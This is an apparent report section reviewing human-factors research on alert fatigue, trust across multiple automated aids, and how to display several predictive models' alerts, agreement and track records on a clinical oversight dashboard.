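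An override may be the right decision, so it doesn't prove fatigue. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 included some that exposed patients to a higher risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. A high override rate can therefore hide dangerous decisions even when most of the overrides are sound. The pooled 95% from the Saudi hospitals has the same weakness, since reviewers there most often judged overrides inappropriate when the alert warned of a drug allergy.

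Many overrides result from problems with the alert itself. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert at the Mayo Clinic over six months and found that eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. A panel of clinicians and technical staff discussed the eight whose volume had stayed steady and traced three to poor design, four to regulatory requirements and one to overlapping work. One of the badly designed alerts prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. A diagnosis such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list could trigger it, whatever the reason for admission, and staff overrode it 98% of the time.

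A quick override also doesn't show what the clinician was thinking. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some no longer noticed certain alerts, some dismissed them after recognising a title or layout, and some read them closely and found the effort tiring. Many who dismissed familiar alerts at a glance did not feel fatigued by them, and a few said these alerts were still useful because they prompted a thought. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as counting clicks.

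### Overload or reasonable discounting

There are two main explanations for why people respond less when alerts multiply. One is overload, where the reviewer has too little time or attention to separate the useful alerts from the rest. The other is reasonable discounting, where the reviewer has learned that most alerts are false and so gives them less weight. If a review takes five minutes, finding one true alert in the bottom group of the table takes about two hours, so a nurse with other patients to see may be right to skip that group.

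One large study of primary care fits both explanations. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. A clinician's yearly number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Drug alerts gave weaker evidence because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had little room to fall.

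Simple arithmetic could produce most of the 30% drop, so it is weaker evidence of overload than it looks. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician rejected every additional reminder and treated the others exactly as before, one more reminder per visit would lower the acceptance rate by 24%. The study's 95% interval for the drop is 18% to 40%, so this explanation remains possible. The study also compared different clinicians, who may have differed in ways it did not measure, such as time pressure and interruptions.

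Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation, a steady loss of response to the same alert over time, and found little sign of it. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season may already have had the vaccine elsewhere. In an earlier study that they cite, by Embi and Leonard, responses did decline. Response rates for alerts that invited doctors to recruit patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) raises the related possibility that overriding alerts becomes a habit. If so, people might go on overriding them for some time after the alerts improve.

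Errors on true alerts help to separate overload from discounting. Discounting alone would lead reviewers to skip alerts that are rarely worth reading, but overload would also make them miss alerts they would have acted on in a quieter hour. One study that Ancker and colleagues cite supports the overload explanation. Experts reviewed overridden drug interaction alerts, and the only factor they could link to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that had arrived at the same time.

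A dashboard team could run a cleaner test using past cases with known outcomes. It would first vary the number of alerts per hour while keeping the PPV constant, then do the reverse. If reviewers are overloaded, they will miss more true alerts in the busier sessions. If they are discounting alerts, they will accept fewer of them, both true and false, as the PPV falls, and the number of alerts will matter little. Extra staff or a quieter room may help with overload, but discounting calls for better alerts, because even a reviewer with time to spare would have little reason to read bad ones.

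*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) found that students in a simulated production task only partly adjusted to how informative a warning was. They kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment, and found them especially hard to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging. Printing a poor model's alert inside the patient's chart may therefore give it more influence than it deserves.

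### Compliance and reliance

Overseers also have to decide what to do when there is no alert. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is taking no action when there is no alert. A perfectly rational overseer's compliance would depend on PPV. Their reliance would depend on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cases without an alert in which nothing is wrong. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

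*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for failures. Eight had no alarm, eight had a perfect alarm, and sixteen had an alarm that was right in only 48 of 80 trials. The errors were all false alarms for eight of those sixteen and all misses for the other eight, and the students knew which kind to expect.

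Misses had the effect the theory predicts. Students whose alarm missed failures gave more attention to the gauge and less to the joystick task, but when the alarm sounded they responded as fast as those with the perfect one (0.37 seconds against 0.41). False alarms did more harm. Students whose alarm sometimes sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, although it never missed a failure and they could safely have trusted its silence. Overall, they detected failures more slowly and less accurately than students with no alarm.

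That experiment had only eight students per group, and each faulty alarm made only one type of error. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, tested alarms that made both types. Sixty students searched blurred images for a target digit, with a red or green cue before each image. Changing the NPV from 75% to 95% had no effect on compliance. But when the NPV stayed at 90%, students relied on the green cue if the red cue had a PPV of 95% and ignored it if the PPV was 75%. The students saw after every image whether they had been right, so false alarms being easier to notice than misses can't alone explain the result.

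Other experiments found effects of different sizes. Wiczorek and colleagues cite work by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses cut reliance sharply, but compliance fell only after a larger drop in PPV. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. It also cites one in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

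A model with a low PPV may do more harm than wasting the overseer's time on false alerts. If the overseer stops believing that "no alert" means "no problem", they will go back to checking patients by hand, and the model will save little work. Its errors may also lower trust in the other models, as the next section explains. Raising the threshold should help restore the overseer's trust, but it also makes the model miss more events, which gives the overseer good reason to rely less on the absence of an alert. The dashboard should therefore state what share of events the model catches at its current threshold.

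### Retiring alerts and grading the rest

Switching off useless alerts has the most direct evidence of any remedy, but the usual measure of success, the override rate, overstates its benefit. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital study by Simpao and colleagues, in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If the pharmacists had been accepting 70 of every 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would accept 70 of the remaining 500. The override rate would fall to 86% even if they paid no more attention to alerts than before. A better measure is how often people act on the true alerts that remain.

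*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 81% of physicians felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread, though 76% still found alerts helpful. After the hospital retired two types, labelled "Powerful Drugs" and "Multiple Prescriptions", the number of alerts fell by about 13,000 a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that the retired alerts had little effect. They may still have prevented some harm, since a rare injury would not show up in prescribing totals.

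Given the Mayo figures, a hospital might start with the few alerts that cause the most overrides, though it may have to keep those that regulators require. Repeated alerts may be another good target, as Ancker and colleagues suggest. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated an earlier one for the same patient. If clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its repeats. A predictive model that rescores patients every 15 minutes can repeat an alert far more often. The dashboard can keep one row per patient and alert again only if the score rises substantially or new test results arrive.

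Retiring a predictive model's weaker alerts also loses some true ones, such as the 30 among the Epic index's moderate-only alerts. A likelihood alarm, which has several levels that reflect how probable the event is, keeps such alerts but marks them as less certain. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, write that three-level alarms can reduce the performance losses seen with on-off alarms, and that the added information can make operators' decisions more accurate. With an on-off alarm, the 890 Epic alerts in the table look identical and have a PPV of 6.3%, but two levels would separate 180 alerts with a PPV of 14% from 710 with a PPV of 4%.

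The levels have to mean the same thing for every model. If each supplier defines its own, "high" will mean a 23% chance of deterioration on one ward and a 14% chance on the other. The team can avoid this by setting common probability bands, such as 5% to 15% and above 15%, and assigning each alert to a band using the model's local record. Graded alarms don't reduce the number of alerts, so they are likely to help more with discounted alerts than with overload.

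### Central screening and alert budgets

In central screening, a separate team reads the alerts and passes on only those that seem real. At UCHealth, as described earlier, at most two of the 61 patients flagged each day deteriorated, but when the central nurses called the ward about a patient, that patient had a better than even chance of deteriorating. The nurses must therefore have passed on fewer than two false flags a day and rejected about 97% of the roughly 59 they saw.

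This improves PPV much more than any threshold change in the example, but the evidence is one hospital group's own account, not a controlled comparison. The joystick experiment suggests why it might work. False alarms did harm partly by drawing attention away from another task, and a dedicated screener isn't also caring for patients at the bedside. But the screener still faces a list that is about 97% false and may begin to discount it. The hospital should check a random sample of rejected flags, because the wards would also see very few false alarms if the screener rejected every flag, including the correct ones.

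If the hospital can't afford a separate team, it can give each model an alert budget, which is the average number of alerts the model may raise per day. The team sets the budgets using the rule for the last alert reviewed, then adjusts each model's threshold to match. The evidence for alert budgets is weaker than the evidence for retiring alerts. The gain from 46 true alerts to 82 is a calculation that assumes the reviewer follows the recommended order.

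Budgets also need some slack. If a reviewer can handle 50 alerts a day and the models raise 50 on average, there will be too many on almost half of days, even if alerts arrive independently. With an average of 40, that happens on about one day in twenty. Real alerts tend to cluster, for example during a flu outbreak, so the team may need more slack than this. A hard daily limit is a poor substitute because it would cut off alerts on the days when more patients are ill.

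Somebody also has to check the budgets when clinical practice changes, even if the software stays the same. At the Mayo Clinic, an alert about missing isolation precautions began firing much more often in April 2023, just after the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The technical team found no error in the alert and no recent change to it.

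## How people judge several models they see together

A dashboard that shows its models side by side relies on the overseer to judge each one separately. Psychologists call this component-specific trust. The alternative is system-wide trust, in which people treat several aids as one system, so one aid's errors change their trust in the others. If overseers show system-wide trust, giving each model its own tile won't be enough to make them treat the models differently.

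### Experiments with two, four and eight gauges

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants watch two gauges while following a moving target in a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability rather than judge each aid independently.

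Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) give some more detail about this work in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants could ignore them. The sample was small and came from one university. There were only two gauges, so the unreliable aid made up half of the system, and its effect on opinions of the other half is not very surprising.

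Later experiments made the unreliable aid a smaller part of the system. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust. Rice and colleagues describe another four-gauge experiment with a similar result. Its participants had no second task, so divided attention can't be the whole explanation.

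*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) describes an experiment with eight gauges. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports results from the same setup, in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid either raised false alarms or missed faults. Both kinds of error made participants depend less on the seven perfect aids. False alarms reduced participants' willingness to act on the other aids' alerts, and their confidence when those aids were silent, more than misses did.

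Simple arithmetic shows what system-wide trust might mean for a larger dashboard. Suppose that people average the reliability of *k* aids, all of them perfect except one that falls short by *d* points. Their estimate for every aid would be

100 − *d*/*k*.

If people averaged the reliability of the aids they see together, they would estimate 87.5% for each of two aids at 100% and 75%. With seven perfect aids and one at 70%, the estimate would be about 96%, which is only 4 points too low for each perfect aid but 26 points too high for the bad one. On a dashboard with many good models and one poor one, averaging would therefore mainly make people trust the poor model too much. However, people can't be averaging in exactly this way, because false alarms and misses would then do equal damage.

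Rice and colleagues also found the effect in two surveys. They asked 94 people in the US to imagine a flight, and told some that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in other devices, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. Another 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and a faulty fuel warning light lowered their trust in other devices, such as the brakes and the cruise control. People who felt most negative about automation failures lost the most trust. Age, income and experience with automation did not predict how much trust people lost.

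These were opinions about imagined events, and some loss of trust may have been sensible. An airline whose oxygen masks drop by mistake may be neglecting its other equipment too. Likewise, if two models on a dashboard share a data feed, a fault in one is a reason to check the other. System-wide trust is a mistake only to the extent that the models' faults are unrelated.

### Evidence that people can tell aids apart

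The claim that people form a single estimate for the whole system is probably too strong. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) review the research and explain that any spillover between aids counts as system-wide trust. In one drone experiment they cite, feedback about every component stopped participants from trusting all the components equally, but an unreliable component still lowered trust in the others.

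Ross (2008) reached a similar conclusion in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, using a simulated search of an office building by robotic vehicles. Participants adjusted their trust and reliance to each agent's actual reliability, but a companion agent of different reliability still biased both. The direction of the bias depended on whether participants thought they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. Lopez and colleagues note that a reliable aid can even seem more trustworthy beside an unreliable one.

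Their own experiment produced such a contrast. They gave 82 students a simulated smart home in which automated aids could set the lights in four rooms. All four aids worked perfectly for 12 trials, but for the next 48, the living-room aid was only 60% reliable. Half of the students heard one voice assistant for the whole house, and the other half heard a different assistant for each room.

With four voices, students' trust in the living-room aid fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale, and trust in the other aids did not change significantly. With one voice, trust in the living-room aid fell from 47 to 21, while average trust in the other three rose from 46 to 65. Lopez and colleagues interpret this rise as system-wide trust, because the other aids had not changed.

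However, 46 was a low rating for aids that never failed, and the researchers acknowledge that the rise may simply have corrected it. By the end, the gap in trust between the good aids and the bad one was 44 points with one voice and 18 points with four, so by this measure the students with one voice told the aids apart better. After the living-room aid began to fail, students sensibly used it less and the other aids more, and the number of voices made no significant difference to this.

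Lopez and colleagues suggest why the gauge experiments had less favourable results. Many studies that found system-wide trust imposed time pressure, a difficult main task or a second task, whereas the smart-home students worked at their own pace. Most participants in this field are undergraduates who use an unfamiliar system for less than an hour. Three older studies ran over several days, and all found component-specific trust. In two of them, by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, and their trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others.

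Working with the same models for months should help a hospital overseer judge each one separately, though being busy, as overseers often are, probably makes this harder. Making the tiles look different may not help much. Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants still showed system-wide trust even though the four drones differed in colour, wing shape and size.

### Four ways a decision can turn out

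Trust ratings don't show whether people follow the right advice. Experiments on AI advice therefore often sort decisions into four outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

Correct adherence and corrective overrides together make up appropriate reliance. When there are only two possible answers, these are the only ways to reach a correct decision, so appropriate reliance is the same as accuracy. But we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a person is good at telling right advice from wrong.

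Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 cases. One reviewer follows it every time and gets 75 right without catching a single error. Another also gets 75 right, by following 60 of the AI's 75 right answers and overriding 15 of its 25 wrong ones. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second reviewer can tell good advice from bad.

In general, if a share *a* of the advice is right, and a person follows a share *f* of the right advice and overrides a share *o* of the wrong advice, then

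accuracy = *af* + (1 − *a*)*o*.

A person who can't tell the difference follows the same share *r* of all advice, so *f* is *r* and *o* is 1 − *r*. Accuracy is then

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*r*.

If an AI is right 75% of the time, following its advice in another 10% of cases, chosen at random, raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. If it is right only 40% of the time, the same change lowers accuracy by 2 points. So a display that only makes people follow the AI more often can look like an improvement when the AI is usually right.

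A better measure of judgement is the share of right advice a person follows minus the share of wrong advice they follow, or *f* − (1 − *o*). It is zero for the first reviewer and 40 points for the second.

### Revealing the assessments behind a fused answer

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used the four outcomes to test whether people benefit from seeing the separate assessments behind fused advice. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience with used cars but were not professional dealers or appraisers. Each person looked at the photographs and specifications of 16 cars and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had decided the correct answers.

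The advice came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, which had assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both. All participants saw this overall assessment. Half also saw the two separate ones, and half of each group received written explanations.

The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time both when the two separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct, and anyone who treated it as a good sign was making a mistake.

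The table gives the results for each half of the participants, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

| | Separate assessments hidden | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 1,005 of 1,440 (69.8%) | 1,076 of 1,440 (74.7%) |
| Wrong advice overridden | 201 of 480 (41.9%) | 172 of 480 (35.8%) |
| Correct decisions | 1,206 of 1,920 (62.8%) | 1,248 of 1,920 (65.0%) |

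Participants who saw the separate assessments followed right advice 71 more times but caught 29 fewer errors. Both differences were statistically significant, but the net gain in accuracy of about 2 points was not. These participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong. The share of right advice they followed was 10.5 points higher than the share of wrong advice they followed, compared with 11.7 points higher for the other half.

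Participants who saw the separate assessments may have been more accurate only because they followed more of the advice, about 5 percentage points more overall. If they had chosen the extra advice at random, their accuracy would have risen by 2.6 points, slightly more than it did. Anyone who followed all the advice would have scored 75%, while the most accurate group, which saw both the separate assessments and the explanations, scored 66.9%.

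Explanations had a similar effect. They raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. Accuracy rose by a significant amount, about 3 points. But the researchers found no sign that explanations affected right and wrong advice differently, so the gain in accuracy isn't evidence of better judgement either.

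Showing participants the separate assessments noticeably changed their behaviour only when the assessments agreed. In those cases, participants followed 80.0% of right advice instead of 70.8%, but overrode 25.0% of wrong advice instead of 37.5%. When the assessments disagreed, participants followed 69.4% of right advice instead of 68.8% and overrode 46.7% of wrong advice instead of 46.2%.

It is not clear why visible disagreement had no effect. Nothing on the screen explained what disagreement meant, and the study did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments. Participants also never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that agreement was uninformative. Their strong response to agreement is easier to understand. Both assessments came from the same model, which can repeat its own errors, but two assessments look like independent evidence.

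### Panels of one, three and five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use advice from several AIs that sometimes disagree. Each of the 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. They answered alone, read advice and explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases with a series of tests, and was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

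Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, the median rose from 64% to 68%. Both differences were significant, but panel size had no significant effect in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

The benefit of three AIs may come more from the advice itself than from how people used it. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. Even with correlated errors, a participant who just followed the majority could have done better than one who followed a single AI.

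The level of agreement among the AIs on the panel affected participants' behaviour much more than the number of AIs did. The table covers cases in which three AIs gave advice and the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to right advice: unanimous | Switched to right advice: 2–1 split | Kept right answer against wrong advice: unanimous | Kept right answer against wrong advice: 2–1 split |
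|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous AI panels persuaded people to drop right answers as well as wrong ones. In the income task, participants switched to unanimous advice 90% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. In the other two tasks, they accepted wrong unanimous advice about as often as right advice. A dissenting AI made them more independent, which helped them keep right answers but also led them to reject more good advice.

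Dissent had a similar effect in panels of five. In the reoffending task, participants who had initially disagreed with the majority switched 67% of the time when all five AIs agreed, 38% when one dissented and 21% when two did. The dating task showed the same pattern. In the income task, one dissenter made no significant difference, but two reduced switching from 88% to 30%.

Tsuchiya and Baba call the response to unanimous panels overreliance, although unanimous advice was highly accurate overall and following it usually helped. The best argument for the label comes from the income task. When participants initially disagreed with three unanimous AIs, their final accuracy was only 57%. Together with the switching rates, this implies that the AIs were right in only about half of those cases. Unanimous advice was accurate overall partly because it included easy cases that nearly everyone got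 right. An overseer who disagrees with a unanimous panel therefore has a reason to look at the case again.

It is also uncertain how much of this was social pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba correlated how often people switched with how much pressure they felt and how intelligent they thought the AIs were. Only 3 of the 18 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to follow the majority, but others said they deliberately counted votes.

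When five AIs split 3–2, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task, and participants became less confident in two of the three. The researchers attribute this to confusion, but another possibility is that such a split contains little useful information. If the models were independent, each was right 70% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the two minority votes would cancel two of the majority's. The majority would then be right 70% of the time, the same as a single model. In a 4–1 split, the majority would be right 93% of the time.

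This can't be the full explanation, because participants' accuracy improved after 2–1 splits, which also have a majority of one vote. The cases that divided five AIs may have been unusually hard. The experiment can't separate the effects of confusion and difficulty, because the AIs' answers determined which cases had unanimous advice.

In another test, 88 of the participants saw panels of three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. Neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly. The different voices in the smart-home experiment also affected what people said about the aids more than how they used them. Giving each model a personality is therefore unlikely to help overseers judge it.

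### When agreement does carry information

The used-car experiment isolated the effect of agreement by ensuring that it gave no information about whether the advice was right. On a real dashboard, agreement is usually some evidence that the advice is right. Suppose the overall advice was right 90% of the time when the separate assessments agreed and 60% of the time when they disagreed, so that it was still right 75% of the time overall. Suppose also that people behaved exactly as they did in the experiment.

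| | Separate assessments hidden | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| Wrong advice followed | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| Difference | 14.5 points | 18.1 points |
| Correct decisions | 63.6% | 67.4% |

If people behaved the same way, showing the separate assessments would now help them tell right advice from wrong, and accuracy would rise by almost 4 points instead of 2. People in the experiment responded to agreement even when they shouldn't have, so the benefit of showing separate assessments depends on how informative agreement is. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separate assessments are useless in practice.

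Even in this more favourable example, people would catch slightly fewer errors, because seeing the assessments disagree would barely change what they did, although most of the wrong advice would now come from those cases. Real users might learn to take disagreement more seriously if they saw how cases turned out. Neither experiment tested this, since participants got no feedback after the practice questions.

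### Using agreement on a dashboard

A team can check whether agreement between models predicts a correct answer by taking past cases with known outcomes and counting how often the combined answer was right when the models agreed and when they disagreed. If the two rates are about the same, a tick labelled "all models agree" will only make people more likely to accept the answer. If the rates differ, for example 90% and 60%, the dashboard can show the relevant rate beside each case. The team should repeat the count when it replaces a model, because two models with the same underlying software may agree more often without being right more often.

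Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate outputs only when they conflict, so that agreement doesn't give false reassurance. This might work for occasional users, but regular overseers would soon learn that the models agree whenever the separate outputs are hidden. Displaying the conflict also had no effect in the experiment. The researchers propose testing displays that explain why the assessments differ or how reliable the advice is in such cases. Until someone tests these displays, it is probably safer to send important disagreements for review automatically than to rely on the overseer to notice them.

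Showing each model's answer beside the combined score is still worthwhile, because an overseer who sees only the combined score can't give the better model more weight. But the overseer can't tell which model is better from the separate answers alone. In the used-car experiment, all the assessments came from one model, and in the panel experiment, all the AIs had the same accuracy. Neither experiment tested the situation more common for overseers, in which the models differ in accuracy and the better one may be outvoted.

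## Showing each model's track record and uncertainty

When two models disagree, the overseer needs to know which one has been right more often in similar cases. A dashboard can help by showing each model's track record near its output. The team must decide which figures to show, in what form, and how close to the alert. Researchers have tested some of these choices, mostly on students and online volunteers.

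### Which figures to show

Suppose a hypothetical sepsis model scored patients over 10,000 four-hour periods, and sepsis followed in 40 of them. The model raised 400 alerts, of which 24 were true. Its positive predictive value is therefore 6% (24 of 400), and its sensitivity is 60% (24 of 40). The record should show both percentages with their counts.

If the model displays probabilities, the team should add a calibration figure for the range in which alerts occur. For example, flagged patients might have an average predicted risk of 9% but an observed rate of 6%. The record also needs the date of the latest outcomes it includes and the date of the last successful check of the model, because a record can be recent while the model's data feed is broken, or old while the feed is working.

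A low positive predictive value (PPV) shown on its own may lead people to dismiss alerts that deserve attention. Sepsis followed in 0.4% of all periods, so a flagged patient's 6% risk is 15 times the average. Showing this comparison beside the PPV would give the overseer a reason to check the alerts.

### Telling people how often an aid is wrong

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), Knocton, Hunter and colleagues asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images with an automated aid that marked suspicious objects. The aid had two settings and was right on 83 of 100 images at both, but its errors differed. At one setting, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 11 of 50 mines. At the other, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 5. The researchers told half of the participants the false alarm rate before each block of images.

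Participants who knew the rate trusted the aid more. They were about equally ready to report a mine at both settings, while the others reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms. But knowing the rate did not make people better at telling mines from other objects. Across both groups, accuracy was 81% and 82% with the aid, compared with 84% in the second block without it.

The wording of the disclosure may have made it less useful. The researchers told participants to expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% of trials, but these were percentages of the images without a mine. Only 12 or 6 of all 100 images produced a false alarm. Someone deciding whether to believe an alert needs a different figure, the share of alerts that are false, which was 12 of 57 (21%) at the noisier setting and 6 of 45 (13%) at the other. A dashboard can avoid this confusion by showing "79 of 100 alerts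 were true" instead of a "false alarm rate".

Showing a confidence figure beside each recommendation did not help in an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). In the experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid that gave the right advice on 24 of 32 turns. The half who also saw the aid's confidence followed its advice 75% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. They followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51%. Neither difference was significant, and the ships passed each other at similar distances in both groups.

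The confidence figures may have been too similar to be useful. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid was right in 7 of 12 difficult scenarios and all 9 easy ones. Students in both groups also had other clues to how difficult a scenario was, and they followed the advice less often in harder scenarios. Repeating the test with calibrated figures that vary more would be worthwhile.

Explaining in advance what an aid takes into account may work better. In an experiment with 72 other students, Pharmer and colleagues explained that the aid considered the navigation rules as well as safety and efficiency. Students followed correct advice to turn left, which went against those rules, 61% of the time, up from 48% in an earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. However, the aid had also changed between the two studies, so the explanation may not account for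 all of the improvement.

I would still show each model's PPV, because an overseer can't divide attention sensibly without it. But the team shouldn't count on people to make better decisions just because they can see the figure. Sorting the alert list by PPV as well, as in the earlier calculation for 500 reviews, would help even those who never read it.

### Beside the alert or one click away

A row has space for only a few figures, so the rest of the record must go on a separate panel. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues tested how much information people request before deciding. Their 192 participants played electricity grid operators who had to decide whether to shut down a power line before winds reached 50 miles per hour. Participants began with one wind forecast and could add up to 19 more, one click at a time.

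When extra forecasts were free, people typically looked at five or six, and they looked at more when the outcome was uncertain. When each forecast cost a cent, they were much more likely to decide after seeing only one. If that forecast was one of the most extreme, their decisions were worse.

Clicking evidently wasn't much of an obstacle, since the free forecasts also required a click and a half-second wait. But opening a panel takes time, and an overseer with hundreds of alerts to review may behave more like the participants who had to pay. The model's name, PPV and number of cases should therefore appear in the row. Breakdowns by patient group can go on the panel, since an overseer is most likely to open it for a doubtful case.

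### Several forecasts on one chart

Much of the research on showing several models' predictions together uses line charts. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 1,299 people in the US. In the first, 200 people saw 16 charts of real COVID-19 death forecasts from November 2021. One chart showed a single median forecast, one showed a 95% interval, and the others showed 2 to 15 forecasts from different research groups. Participants rated how trustworthy each chart was and predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

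People's trust rose with the number of forecasts shown and levelled off at about six to nine. They trusted the interval most, at about 20 points out of 100 above a chart with nine forecasts, and the median second most. Deaths fell by 32%, but people who saw either of these two charts were among the least likely to predict a fall. In the second experiment, with 299 people, those who saw the interval again trusted it highly and predicted poorly. Trust did not clearly level off in the group whose charts left out the most extreme forecasts.

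People who made poor predictions may have read the interval correctly but followed a central forecast that turned out to be wrong. Each experiment used forecasts from a single week, so it can't separate the effect of a bad display from that of a bad forecast.

The third experiment gives clearer evidence of misunderstanding. Padilla and colleagues showed 800 people the same interval, but told different groups that it was a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% interval. Average trust was 51, 53, 70 and 67 points respectively. People noticed the label but trusted a 25% interval about as much as a 50% one. An overseer may similarly trust a band on a dashboard without understanding how often the outcome should fall inside it.

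When a chart shows every model's forecast, the lines soon overlap. *Striking a Balance* (2024) tested a compromise in two experiments, with 695 and 389 people. The researchers sorted 24 to 44 forecasts into eight groups by their final values and displayed one from each group, so outlying forecasts could keep their own lines. In the first experiment, people who saw these eight forecasts made predictions with about 16% less error than people who saw every forecast. In the second, the improvement was about 11% and only just significant. People who saw an interval had about the same error as those who saw every forecast, but the range of outcomes they thought possible included the actual result less often.

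Intervals can also hide disagreement. If two models predict 5 admissions and two predict 15, a band centred on 10 suggests that 10 is the most likely number, although no model predicted it. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people to identify patterns in the forecasts of 22 climate models. People who saw intervals tended to assume that the forecasts clustered around the middle. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people who saw all 22 lines were 64 percentage points more likely to identify the pattern than those who saw a 50% interval inside a 95% interval.

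A dashboard often has only a few models to show. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 500 people each. Many people tried to average the forecasts by eye, while others picked one as the best. Some relied on accidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed.

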